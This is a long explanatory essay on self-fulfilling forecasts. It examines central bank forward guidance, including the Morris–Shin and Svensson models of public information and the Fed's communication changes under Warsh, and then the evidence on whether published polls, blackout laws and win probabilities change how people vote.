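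The Bank's original mistake was expecting rates to stay low for years. Many other central banks also expected their rates to stay low until 2023 or 2024, but the Bank's guidance made its mistake more damaging. The Bank might have limited the damage by explaining what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected, but it published nothing about this. The board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. That worry was reasonable in 2020, when the Bank wanted to insure against a catastrophe. The three-year yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day the Bank announced its first package of measures, though nobody can say how much of this was due to the guidance.

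The Bank now prefers general guidance over short periods and does not intend to publish its own rate path.

### The Fed in 2021 and 2022

The Fed set no fixed date or yield target, but its guidance was also hard to abandon quickly. In September 2020 it said it would keep its rate near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on course to exceed that moderately for some time. In early 2021 its policymakers' median projection showed no rate rise until after 2023. The Fed had also told investors that it would give plenty of warning before winding down its bond purchases, and that it would wind them down before raising its rate.

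Consumer price inflation reached 5% in May 2021. The Fed began to reduce its asset purchases in November, ended them in March 2022 and raised its interest rate that month. By the end of 2022 its interest rate was above 4%.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay the guidance caused. For most of 2021 the Fed's leaders thought inflation would soon pass, so they would probably have waited a while anyway. Their announced order of steps probably mattered more towards the end of the year, when they had changed their minds but were still buying bonds.

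Guidance also helped the Fed to catch up. As officials began to signal rate rises, the yield on two-year government bonds went from about 0.3% at the end of September 2021 to almost 2% by the day of the first rise, so borrowing costs had already increased a good deal before the Fed changed its rate. A central bank whose forecasts investors had learned to ignore would not have had this advantage.

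### How much weight does a public forecast get?

A forecaster who is free to change course can still have too much influence. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want their estimates to be both right and close to everyone else's. Traders are in roughly this position, because the price they can get for a bond next week depends on what other traders think it is worth.

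In the model, each person chooses a number, such as an estimate of next year's inflation. They lose by being far from the truth and by being further from other people's choices than others are. The weight on the second motive is r, which lies between 0 and 1. The best choice is then

(1 − r) × (best estimate of the truth) + r × (best estimate of the average choice).

Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has a private estimate with its own independent error. Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of a private estimate, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). Morris and Shin showed that in equilibrium it gets

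α/(α + β(1 − r)).

This is larger whenever r is above zero, because the public forecast is evidence about the truth and also a good guide to what other people will choose, since they have all seen it.

Suppose the public forecast is as precise as a private estimate and r is 0.75. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give each a weight of 0.5. But if everyone else puts a weight w on the public forecast, the best reply is to give it 0.5 + 0.375w. When the others choose 0.5, the best reply is about 0.69. If everyone then chooses 0.69, the best reply rises to about 0.76. Repeating this step gives 0.78 and eventually settles at 0.8, where everyone's weight is the best reply to everyone else's.

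Suppose the central bank's inflation forecast is one percentage point too high. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average estimate will be 0.8 points too high instead of 0.5, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. Each person gains by staying close to the crowd, but in the model these gains come at other people's expense, so only accuracy counts for society as a whole.

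Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public forecast can do harm if the public is already well informed. When the forecast becomes slightly more precise, people rely on it more, and they may lose more by neglecting their private estimates than they gain from the added precision.

### How bad would the forecast have to be?

Commentators took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model and showed that it usually supports the opposite conclusion. More precise public information lowers welfare only if

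α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, which it reaches when r is 0.75. Extra precision can therefore hurt only if the variance of the public forecast's error is more than eight times that of a private estimate, so its typical error is almost three times as large. For other values of r above 0.5, the public forecast has to be even less accurate, and if r is 0.5 or less, extra precision never hurts.

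The figures below come from the model with r set to 0.75. Errors are average squared errors, scaled so that someone with only a private estimate has an error of 1.

| Precision of public forecast relative to private estimate | Weight it gets | Error | Error if people cared only about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One half | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
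| Equal | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

A public forecast leaves people worse off than having none if it is less than half as precise as a private estimate, but they clearly benefit if it is equally precise. Svensson argued that central banks easily meet this standard because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does, and he cited evidence that Fed forecasts had been more accurate than private ones.

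The comment answers the question of whether to publish, but people still overreact. With equal precision, their error is 0.68 when it could have been 0.50.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), but pointed out that if r is close to 1, the public forecast has to be almost as precise as a private estimate to be better than nothing. Their more important objection was to the assumption that everyone's errors are independent, because the same mistaken conventional wisdom may affect both the public and the central bank.

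They gave an example with two people whose private estimates share part of their error. The central bank has two indicators, and only the first contains that shared error. If the shared error in the first is as large as the independent error in the second, the bank's most accurate forecast combines the two and has half the error variance of the second alone. Yet people's average squared error is 0.39 with the combined forecast, compared with 0.35 when the bank publishes only the second indicator. This happens with r at 0.5, where extra precision could never hurt in the original model. The combined forecast repeats an error that people already have, and they treat the agreement as a reason for confidence.

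Svensson thought it more sensible to assume the bank's first indicator has only half as much of the shared error. Under that assumption, the combined forecast is much better to publish, with an error of 0.20. Who is right therefore depends on how far a central bank makes the same mistakes as its audience, which neither side measured.

Morris and colleagues also worried that a central bank that watches market prices for signs of where the economy is going will see "merely its own reflection" if traders base those prices on its forecasts. Australia's yield target was an extreme case. While the Reserve Bank was holding the three-year yield down, that yield could not show what investors expected, and rates of similar maturity eventually moved well away from it.

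Other models give different answers because they treat coordination differently. In Hellwig's model, large price differences between firms are wasteful, so an announcement that brings prices together always improves welfare. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, found that the lessons of Morris and Shin's model do not carry over to a standard model of the business cycle. The case against public forecasts is therefore weak as a general rule, but it is still plausible that people give these forecasts too much weight when they gain mainly by anticipating each other, as they often do in financial markets.

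### Do forecasters neglect the economy?

Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, looked for this effect in more than 300,000 reports that 26 teams of professional forecasters wrote over 26 years. On average, a quarter of the research in the reports was about the Fed or prompted by it. That share rose from about 20% to 40% as Fed meetings approached, partly because the teams did less independent work on the economy.

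Milo then compared teams that made forecasts on the same date. Teams with a share of Fed research one standard deviation higher (about 15 percentage points) had errors about 0.02 points smaller when forecasting the Fed's rate over the next three quarters. Their errors were 0.05 points larger for economic growth and 0.14 points larger for inflation. These differences are small, but they are in the direction Morris and Shin's argument would suggest.

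The comparison doesn't show that the Fed's communication caused the errors, because teams choose what to study. A team that specialises in interest rates may be weaker on inflation for other reasons. If the Fed published less, forecasters might study the economy, or they might work harder at guessing what the Fed was thinking. In the 1990s, when the Fed explained much less, a US television channel tried to predict rate changes from the thickness of chair Alan Greenspan's briefcase. Milo's model allows for both responses, and the data fit better with the view that communication draws attention away from the economy.

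### Scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England asked Bernanke to review its forecasting after UK inflation reached 11% in 2022. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's recent errors had been large but similar to those of other forecasters. Much of his advice concerned outdated software and models. He also thought the Bank gave too much prominence to a central forecast based on the path of interest rates that markets expected, which its policy committee might not agree with.

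Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish scenarios alongside the central forecast. A scenario is a set of assumptions about the economy and their consequences, which readers can compare with other scenarios. He advised the Bank to drop fan charts because they show how uncertain a forecast is without explaining why. He left open whether it should publish its own rate path.

A scenario can make it easier for a central bank to change course. Suppose a bank expects to keep its rate at 4%, but also publishes a scenario in which wages grow faster and it raises the rate to 5%. If wages do grow faster, the bank will already have explained why it is raising the rate. Had the Reserve Bank of Australia published a scenario with a quick recovery and a rate rise in 2022, borrowers would at least have had a warning. The Bank drew much the same lesson in its reviews. People may still remember only the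 central forecast, though, and a bank that wants to influence behaviour strongly in a crisis may not want to publish scenarios.

The Bank of England adopted parts of this advice fairly quickly. In late 2024 it organised its discussion around three cases for how persistent inflation might be. In May 2025 it published figures for two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes of its meetings have included a statement by each of the nine committee members, so readers can see disagreements that a single forecast hides. Its 2025 reports still had a central forecast based on the path of interest rates that markets expected, so traders could still read a message about interest rates into it.

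### The Fed under Kevin Warsh

The Fed pulled back more sharply in 2026. At his first meeting as chair, on 17 June, Kevin Warsh shortened the post-meeting statement and removed its guidance about the next rate moves. He also declined to submit a rate projection, or "dot", as Saphir reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (2026). One of five task forces is reviewing the Fed's communications. Their leaders include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Warsh hoped to hear the task forces' first views in the autumn and expected most of them to finish by the end of the year, according to Derby's *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026).

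The Fed still publishes its projections, and its other policymakers can submit dots. But the chair usually has more influence over the rate than anyone else on the committee, so a dot plot without the chair's view is a poorer guide to what the Fed will do.

Warsh thinks markets have become too dependent on the Fed's guidance, and that guidance works better in crises and downturns, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). He has also argued that investors will pay more attention to economic data if the Fed communicates less. In *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026), the economist Tim Mahedy agreed that published forecasts had been limiting committee members' choices, but he thought Warsh had managed the change badly.

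Two former Fed officials had made the opposing case long before. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair, stressed in 1998 that monetary policy works mainly through longer-term rates and other market prices, and Bernanke argued in 2004 that open communication brings investors' expectations closer to those of policymakers. On this view, a quieter Fed gives up some control over longer-term rates and will surprise investors more often. In February 1994 the Fed surprised investors by raising its rate for the first time in five years, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 2.4% that day.

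Some of Warsh's colleagues want a smaller change. Fed governor Christopher Waller accepted less communication but did not want to abandon guidance, as the journalist Kyle Campbell reported in *Fed's Waller says forward guidance 'more art than science'* (2026).

Less guidance could also make borrowing more expensive, because investors want a higher yield when future rates are harder to predict. A few days after the change, George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that mortgage rates might be about a quarter of a percentage point higher as a result. A rise from 6.5% to 6.75% would add about $66 a month to the payments on a thirty-year loan of $400,000.

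The evidence since then is thin. Between the July and September meetings, yields on two- to ten-year government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list many possible causes, including strong economic data, geopolitical tension and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure. Investors had thought a rate rise likely, so the Fed's September increase did not surprise them. The minutes attribute the shift in expectations partly to the Fed's own communications, which suggests that the Fed still guides markets without formal guidance.

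At his 28 October press conference, Warsh said that the committee had observed "bouts of volatility" in financial markets but was not surprised by them (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Researchers could compare price changes in the half hour around Fed announcements before and after June, but Warsh had chaired only four meetings by the end of November. Even clearly larger changes would be hard to interpret, because they could simply mean that more news had built up between announcements, as it does between sets of projections.

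Warsh also announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would cover only long-term strategy, with no vote on the interest rate, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. Investors will then have fewer regular chances to learn about the committee's plans.

Both Warsh and the Reserve Bank of Australia still see a use for strong guidance in a crisis, when a central bank may have little room to cut interest rates. But forecasts are also least reliable in a crisis, and the Reserve Bank issued its failed guidance during one.

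## Do published polls change how people vote?

A central bank that dislikes the reaction to its forecast can change its interest rate, but a polling company has no such power over an election. A poll estimates how people would vote today, though newspapers and voters treat it as a forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed, with elections in mind, that a published forecast can still be right after people have reacted to it.

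Polls could change votes in four ways. In the bandwagon effect, some people may join the leading side because they like to win or because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. In the underdog effect, some may shift to the trailing side out of sympathy or a sense of fairness. Tactical voters may give up on a preferred candidate who cannot win and back an acceptable one who can. A poll may also affect whether people vote at all.

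A bandwagon effect makes a poll self-fulfilling, and an underdog effect makes it self-defeating. With tactical voting, more than one possible poll result can come true. Suppose 40% of voters support a conservative, and the other 60% are split evenly between two progressives but mainly want the conservative to lose. If a poll shows either progressive slightly ahead of the other, the trailing progressive's supporters switch and the leading one wins with 60%. As with the bank that had three correct forecasts, the published figure determines which outcome occurs. *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, by Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, cites laboratory elections in which polls often helped voters coordinate.

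For turnout, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, start from a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C.

P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the sense of duty and C is the time and effort voting takes. A poll mainly affects P, which is close to zero in any large electorate. Polls should therefore matter only to people whose sense of duty roughly balances the time and effort of voting, or who greatly overestimate P, as many people seem to do.

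The effect on the result depends on who stays at home. The poll is self-defeating if the leader's supporters become complacent, and self-fulfilling if the other side's supporters become discouraged. Discouragement raises the leader's vote share as a bandwagon effect would, but without anyone changing their mind. In an electorate of 100 people divided 52 to 48, the leader's share rises to 54% if four supporters of the trailing side stay at home.

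Polls can also increase turnout. During a Danish referendum, an exit poll suggested the proposal might fail. Turnout rose in the final hours, the proposal passed, and some observers credited the exit poll. They may have been right, but they could not know how many people would have voted late anyway.

### Rising polls and rising votes

The same problem affects most evidence from real campaigns. If a party leader does well in a television debate, the party gains in the polls and then gains votes, even if nobody reads the polls. Anyone who compares polls with election results will find that good polls come before good results.

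Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, tried to address this problem with daily data. Interviewers had questioned a new sample of Germans on each of the 55 days before the 2021 federal election. The researchers matched 5,291 people's answers with the polls published the day before each interview. For five of the six main parties, they found no clear link between a party's latest poll share and people's intention to vote for it.

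The exception was the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which rose the most during those weeks and led the polls for the last month. When its poll share was one standard deviation higher, a typical respondent had about an 18.5% chance of intending to vote for it, rather than 17%. The link was stronger among people who remembered seeing a poll in the previous week, as you would expect if there were a bandwagon effect.

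But people's intentions were also related to SPD polls published the day after their interview, which they could not have seen. Across the six parties, the earlier poll had the stronger link for three and the later poll for the other three, as we would expect if the polls had no influence. This doesn't rule out a bandwagon effect for the SPD, because a poll published on Tuesday often reflects interviews from the weekend, and so measures much the same opinions as a survey on Monday. But general changes in opinion could explain the whole pattern.

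The null result for the other parties is also weaker than it looks, because voting intentions in these interviews hardly changed from day to day, which left little variation for the polls to explain. Many people had probably made up their minds before August. German researchers had already disagreed about the effect of polls in the 2005 election. One analysis found a bandwagon effect for the SPD. Another, which used a different statistical model and time lag, found that polls affected people's intention to vote and their expectations about coalitions, but not their choice of party.

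### What happens when researchers control who sees a poll?

Experimenters can isolate a poll's effect by deciding at random who sees it. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations, so their votes had some real consequences. When participants could see polls, votes for the most popular option increased by 7% on average. The extra votes came from both unpopular and moderately popular options, and the effect was similar under different voting systems.

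An American survey experiment in 2011 measured how far people move towards a reported majority. Its 234 participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. They then saw a figure for public support, chosen at random between 20% and 80%, and answered again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% raised their own support by about 8 points. The effect was clear only for free trade (13.5 points), an issue that did not divide the parties and on which many participants had no firm view. The effects for troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and public funding of elections were too small to distinguish from chance. People who started with strong opinions changed their answers least.

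Following a majority can also be sensible if other people know something useful. Boukouras and colleagues created this situation in laboratory elections with 375 participants, in groups of fifteen. Seven voters in each group knew the quality of both candidates and eight did not. Before each election, the computer ran five small polls, from which the uninformed voters could learn something about quality. In some sessions everyone saw all five polls, and in others they saw only the two with the best results for a candidate called K.

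The selected polls raised K's average vote share by 16 percentage points compared with sessions in which voters saw all five, and by 8.6 points compared with sessions in which they saw two chosen at random. In another experiment, the researchers told voters in advance how they had selected the polls, and K still gained 6.1 points. Voters had fifteen elections to learn how misleading the polls were, but there was only limited evidence that the effect faded.

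These candidates had no history, and voters had no loyalty to them beyond the political positions the computer assigned. This may be a bit like a primary election or a local contest between unknown candidates, but it is less like a general election between established parties.

Other simulations are closer to a real campaign. The book *The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021) reports ten experiments in six countries. Participants followed an invented campaign, and only a randomly chosen group had access to polls. *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations* (Barnfield, 2023) cites the book in support of the view that evidence for a bandwagon effect is limited.

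An average effect near zero could hide voters moving in opposite directions. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, studied Polish voters before the 2019 parliamentary election and then ran two experiments with simulated elections, with 1,424 participants in all. People who knew less about politics were more likely to move towards the leader, while people concerned about fairness were more likely to move towards the trailing side. In the first section's terms, an electorate contains both trackers and hermits, and the mix probably varies between elections.

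Voters also react to changes in the polls. In six experiments with over 14,000 people in Britain, Barnfield tested how such changes affect expectations. One experiment described a race in which Party A had 44% and Party B had 40%. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who learned that B had gained three points over the past month rated its chance of winning half a point higher than people who saw only the current figures. A gain of nine points raised the rating by 0.84.

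In another of these experiments, some people saw B at 40% in two successive polls and others saw it rise from 37% to 40%. The second group rated B's chances higher, even though two polls at 40% are better evidence that a party really has 40%. A three-point rise could easily be sampling error, so a party can appear to have momentum when its support hasn't changed.

The experiments did not measure votes, and a party does not necessarily gain votes when people expect it to do better. Barnfield's thesis, *The Bandwagon Effect*, reports effects in both directions. Voters who saw polls with Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him. In Britain in 2017, voters who saw polls in which Labour was gaining became more likely to vote Labour. Growing support may attract voters while a safe lead makes them complacent, but the two elections also differed in their candidates,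 parties and voting systems, so these results cannot establish that.

### Voting after the result is known

For decades, France's voting schedule created an unplanned experiment. Its territories in the Caribbean, South America, the North Atlantic and Polynesia are hours behind Paris, but they voted on the same Sunday as the mainland until 2005, when the government moved their vote to Saturday. At 8 p.m. in Paris, when it was early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in Polynesia, television channels announced estimates of the result that were usually within 0.3 percentage points for each candidate. These territories had only about 1.5% of French voters, so many people there voted knowing who had won.

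Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared France's western overseas territories with its eastern ones, which had always voted before the result was known. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. Subtracting the eastern rise from the western one removes changes that affected both, such as a more exciting campaign, and leaves an effect of about 11 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Other versions of the calculation gave between 6 and 18 points. There was no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections. This supports the explanation that knowing the mainland result had discouraged people from voting, because each territory elects its own members of parliament and the mainland result does not settle those contests.

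Their evidence of a bandwagon effect is much weaker. Before the reform, candidates who did well on the mainland tended to do well in the western territories too, and afterwards the relationship reversed. The estimate uses 60 observations, but those after 2005 cover only two elections with two rounds each, so the reversal depends on four mainland results. It may just reflect which candidates ran in 2007 and 2012. Morton and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether voters changed sides or supporters of the losing candidate stayed at home.

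Evidence from mainland France gives the turnout effect some support. French media are not allowed to publish exit polls while people are still voting, but Belgian and Swiss media do. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimated that turnout in the presidential run-off fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after foreign outlets published exit polls. The effect should be smaller than overseas, since many people had already voted and others never saw the figures.

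Brazil's 2018 presidential election provides more direct evidence of people changing sides. New fingerprint readers caused long queues, and some people were still waiting to vote at 7 p.m. Brasília time, when officials began to release the count. Jair Bolsonaro was far ahead. In the first round, his share was 5.7 percentage points higher at voting machines still open at that time than at comparable machines that had closed. The share was 7.4 points lower for Fernando Haddad, who came second, and 2 points lower for Ciro Gomes, who came third.

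Tactical voting could explain some of this, because supporters of Gomes may have preferred Bolsonaro to Haddad, but it cannot explain the run-off, which had only two candidates. In that round, Bolsonaro's share was 11.8 points higher at the late machines and Haddad's was 12.1 points lower. Blank and spoiled ballots hardly changed, so disappointed voters refusing to choose do not seem to explain the difference.

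The size of this estimate is hard to believe. The estimated loss is about 28% of the votes Haddad would otherwise have received at those machines. Even if every Haddad supporter who voted after 7 p.m. had switched to Bolsonaro, more than a quarter of his supporters there would have had to vote that late. In most of the country, officials had stopped admitting new voters two hours earlier. Nearly all of these late voters would also have had to switch, in one of the most polarised elections in Brazil's history.

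Voters in places with late machines had not been unusually hostile to Haddad's party in 2014, and the pattern did not appear at machines that closed late but before the count came out. These checks make a simple explanation less likely, but the late machines probably differed in some way that was left out of the comparison. Some voters may well have joined the winner, though surely fewer than the estimate implies.

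### Does a high chance of winning keep voters at home?

Since 2008, American news sites have increasingly published the probability that a candidate will win, calculated from many polls. The same evidence looks very different in this form. Suppose a candidate has 52% in a two-way race, with a margin of error of 4 points. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 2.04 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the candidate really has more than half the vote is

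Φ((52 − 50) / 2.04) = Φ(0.98) ≈ 84%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard errors. A reader who sees "52 to 48" will expect a close race, and one who sees "84 to 16" may not.

The higher figure also depends heavily on the assumed error. Westwood and colleagues cite research that found polls' total error to be about twice the sampling error that many of them report. Doubling the standard error in the example lowers the chance of winning to 69%. They argue that neglecting this additional error led many forecasters to give Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning in 2016.

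A survey experiment with 4,151 Americans compared forecasts given as a probability of winning with forecasts given as a vote share. People who saw the probability were more certain that the leader would win than people who saw the equivalent vote share, and about one in ten mistook the probability for a vote share. The researchers then ran a game that simulated elections. Participants voted less as the published probability moved away from 50%, but published vote shares had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

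Probabilities don't always have more influence than polls. In a version of the experiment on policy opinions, people saw the chance that a policy would pass instead of its level of support, and their opinions did not change. A probability may discourage people from voting without persuading them to change sides, since it gives less information about what other people think.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Clinton in 2016, partly because the sites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. More than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected to win comfortably. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected either side to win comfortably were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. Even if forecasts had caused all of the Democrats' confidence, and confidence had caused the whole difference in turnout, the forecasts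 would have kept less than 1% of Democrats at home. That could still matter, because Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. But many Democrats would have expected to win even without the forecasts, so the true effect was probably much smaller.

Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether telling people a race is close makes them more likely to vote. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave American voters poll results showing either a close or a lopsided race. The results changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their likelihood of voting. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between poll information and turnout, though the researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much their messages changed people's beliefs.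 Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*.

The way the message reaches people may explain part of the disagreement. Westwood and colleagues point out that messages about how close a race is have had no effect when researchers sent them on postcards, which people may not read, but have raised turnout among people reached by telephone. The null results are also compatible with the voting game. Gerber and colleagues told people about polls, and in the game win probabilities reduced voting but vote shares did not. The evidence that probabilities reduce turnout comes mainly from that game, where participants had little to look at apart from the forecast.

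The odds on prediction markets, where people bet on the result, are also win probabilities, so readers could misunderstand them in the same way. They may also look more independent of published forecasts than they are. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 basis points. Traders may have been reacting to the same partial results, but Westwood and colleagues think the forecast moved both markets. If they are right, the betting odds that evening were not independent confirmation of the forecast.

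### The likely size in a real election

Ordinary polls probably change the result of a national election between well-known parties by less than a percentage point in most cases. The change is more likely to favour the leader when voters know little about the candidates, and an obvious winner can reduce turnout. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to predict their direction in a particular race.

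Laboratory effects are probably larger because participants have little else to go on. In an experiment, one group sees a poll and the other sees none. Real voters have usually seen dozens, so one more changes their beliefs very little, and many of them have supported the same party for years. The overseas French and the late voters in Brazil were also unusual, because they learned the actual result or a large part of the count. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how voters respond to a poll showing a three-point lead a month before the election.

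Experiments can also miss effects that build up over a campaign. A party that looks likely to win may attract donors, volunteers and news coverage, which then bring in votes from people who never read a poll. Separating this effect from the party's underlying popularity is at least as hard as it was in the SPD's case.

Suppose, generously, that voters in a real election respond to polls as strongly as the Americans in the policy experiment did, by about 0.135 points for every point of reported support. A candidate who would get 52% if nobody published a poll then gets

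52 + 0.135 × (v − 50)

when the published figure is v. The fixed point is about 52.3%. The slope is so shallow that there is only one, and a pollster who ignored the reaction and published 52% would be wrong by less than a third of a point, well within the normal error of a poll.

The same shift looks larger as a probability of winning. In a race where a forecast of 52% of the vote means an 84% chance of winning, a forecast of 52.3% means about 87%. Near a tie, an effect too small for any pollster to detect could decide who wins.

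## How do pollsters, broadcasters and lawmakers limit the effect of polls?

Polling companies almost never correct their figures for the effect of publication on voters. The correction would usually be far smaller than a poll's ordinary error, and in most races the pollster would have to guess whether to add or subtract it.

Pollsters do make much larger corrections of other kinds. Stéphane Hoynck, secretary general of France's polling regulator, the Commission des sondages, gave an example at a March 2025 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France* (2025). Jean-Marie Le Pen won almost 17% of the vote in the first round of the 2002 presidential election, but in later telephone polls as few as 5% to 7% of respondents said they had voted for him. Pollsters gave those respondents extra weight and could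 judge how much because they knew the real result.

Pollsters have no record of how an election would have gone without polls. A pollster who added a fraction of a point for a bandwagon effect would be publishing a theory about voters, and the party disadvantaged by the adjustment could fairly ask for the evidence.

### Is a poll only a snapshot?

Pollsters often say that a poll shows opinion on the days of the interviews and does not forecast the result. Before the March 2026 run-off in the Paris municipal election, the polling firm Elabe said in a note on a poll that its results were in no way predictive of the vote. Hoynck likewise called a poll a photograph of opinion at one moment.

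This is a fair description of a poll taken six months before an election, when some candidates may not have entered the race, but it is less convincing for the last polls of a campaign. At the same hearing, the commission's president, Jean Gaeremynck, praised the final polls of 2024 for predicting the vote very well, and French law describes the commission's field as electoral forecasting. Members of the British Polling Council, an association of polling firms, tell readers there is a 90% chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the published figure. That estimate comes from comparing earlier polls with election results, which makes sense only if a late poll is a kind of forecast.

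Pierre-Yves Cadalen, a member of parliament, objected that if pollsters can blame every miss on a late change of opinion, nothing could ever show a poll to be wrong. Pollsters can test that excuse, though, by interviewing the same people again after the election and counting how many changed their minds.

A pollster's note that a poll is not a forecast hardly changes the poll's effect on voters. Someone who abandons a third-placed candidate because of a poll is still using it as a forecast.

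### Blackout laws

A blackout law forbids publishing new polls shortly before an election. France adopted one in 1977, partly because lawmakers thought polls could influence voters and partly because firms without scientific methods were passing off their figures as polls. The *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* originally banned publication for a week before each round of voting. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled that the week-long ban was disproportionate and violated the right to free expression. Parliament then cut the ban to polling day and the day before.

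For a national election, the ban now runs from the start of Saturday until the last polling stations on the mainland close on Sunday. Media may still discuss older polls if they give the publication date, the pollster and the original publisher. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €75,000. The ban covers only publication, so parties and companies can still poll for their own use.

About half the world's countries have similar limits. The pollsters' associations WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023) asked 200 experts about the rules in 157 countries. The law limited publication before elections in 46% of the countries and did not in 34%, while 15% had no election polls. Six countries had bans of 30 days or more. Frankovic and Jodice's presentation of the results, *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (2024), reported bans in 79% of Latin American countries and 65% of European ones. Half of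 the Latin American bans lasted a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five in Europe. The median ban in the associations' previous survey was 4.5 days (WAPOR, *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017*).

Canada banned the publication of new polls in the last 72 hours of a campaign until 1998, when the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)*. The government had argued that polls look scientific but have weaknesses that the public rarely hears about, and that nobody has time to rebut a misleading poll so late in a campaign. The majority held that the ban unjustifiably limited free expression. *Horse race of another kind*, a 1999 commentary on the case, quotes Justice Bastarache's opinion that it was "gravely insulting" to suggest that voters needed shielding from such information. Parliament later passed a narrower law that bans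 new polls only on election day and requires publishers to disclose how pollsters conducted them.

### Are bans worth having?

The Canadian government's point about time is the best argument for a short ban. France's regulator, the Commission des sondages, can order a media outlet to publish a correction to a faulty poll as prominently as the poll, but it first has to examine the data and hear the pollster's defence. In *La réforme de la législation relative aux sondages d'opinion en matière électorale*, the commission estimated that this takes at least 48 hours, or 24 in exceptional cases. A ban of a day or two therefore gives it some chance of correcting the last polls before people vote. The commission also suggested that if parliament shortened the ban, pollsters could submit their technical details 24 hours before publishing, so that any correction could appear almost immediately.

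Protecting undecided voters is a weaker reason for a ban, because ordinary polls probably have little effect on a national result. A ban also leaves voters with the last forecast they saw. Critics of the one-week ban objected early on that voters would go to the polls with a false picture of opinion, and the Commission des sondages recorded this objection in its first report.

Outdated polls can do damage when voters are trying to coordinate. Before the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, polls generally showed the Socialist Lionel Jospin ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen for second place. Many left-wing voters supported minor candidates instead, and Jospin missed the run-off by less than a percentage point. The polls may have been partly self-defeating, since some of those voters would probably have backed Jospin if they had known he was in danger. A longer blackout would have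 made it less likely that a late poll could warn them.

Bans also favour people who can pay for their own polls. In France, a poll does not count as published if it stays within a restricted circle, so a party or an investment fund can see new polls on the eve of an election while most voters cannot. British law allows private exit polls but forbids publishing them before voting ends. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that hedge funds had bought private polls, including exit polls, for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and used them to trade the pound.

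Some French politicians want tighter rules anyway. In April 2026, Léaument, Panot and colleagues (2026) introduced a bill that would ban polls of voting intentions until the deadline for candidates to register, and polls about a second round until the first-round results are official. The sponsors point to the 2024 parliamentary election, in which almost every poll showed the far-right National Rally winning, but a left-wing alliance came first. They ask how many people stayed at home because they thought the National Rally was certain to win.

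They treat those polls as errors, but voters and parties may have changed the outcome in response to the same danger the polls showed. Between the two rounds, more than 200 candidates withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against the National Rally. If fear of a National Rally majority caused many of these withdrawals, the forecasts were self-defeating and helped the sponsors' own side. But the first-round results would have caused alarm even without polls. Projections made after the withdrawals still gave the National Rally too many seats, so ordinary error also played a part.

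### How figures get past a ban

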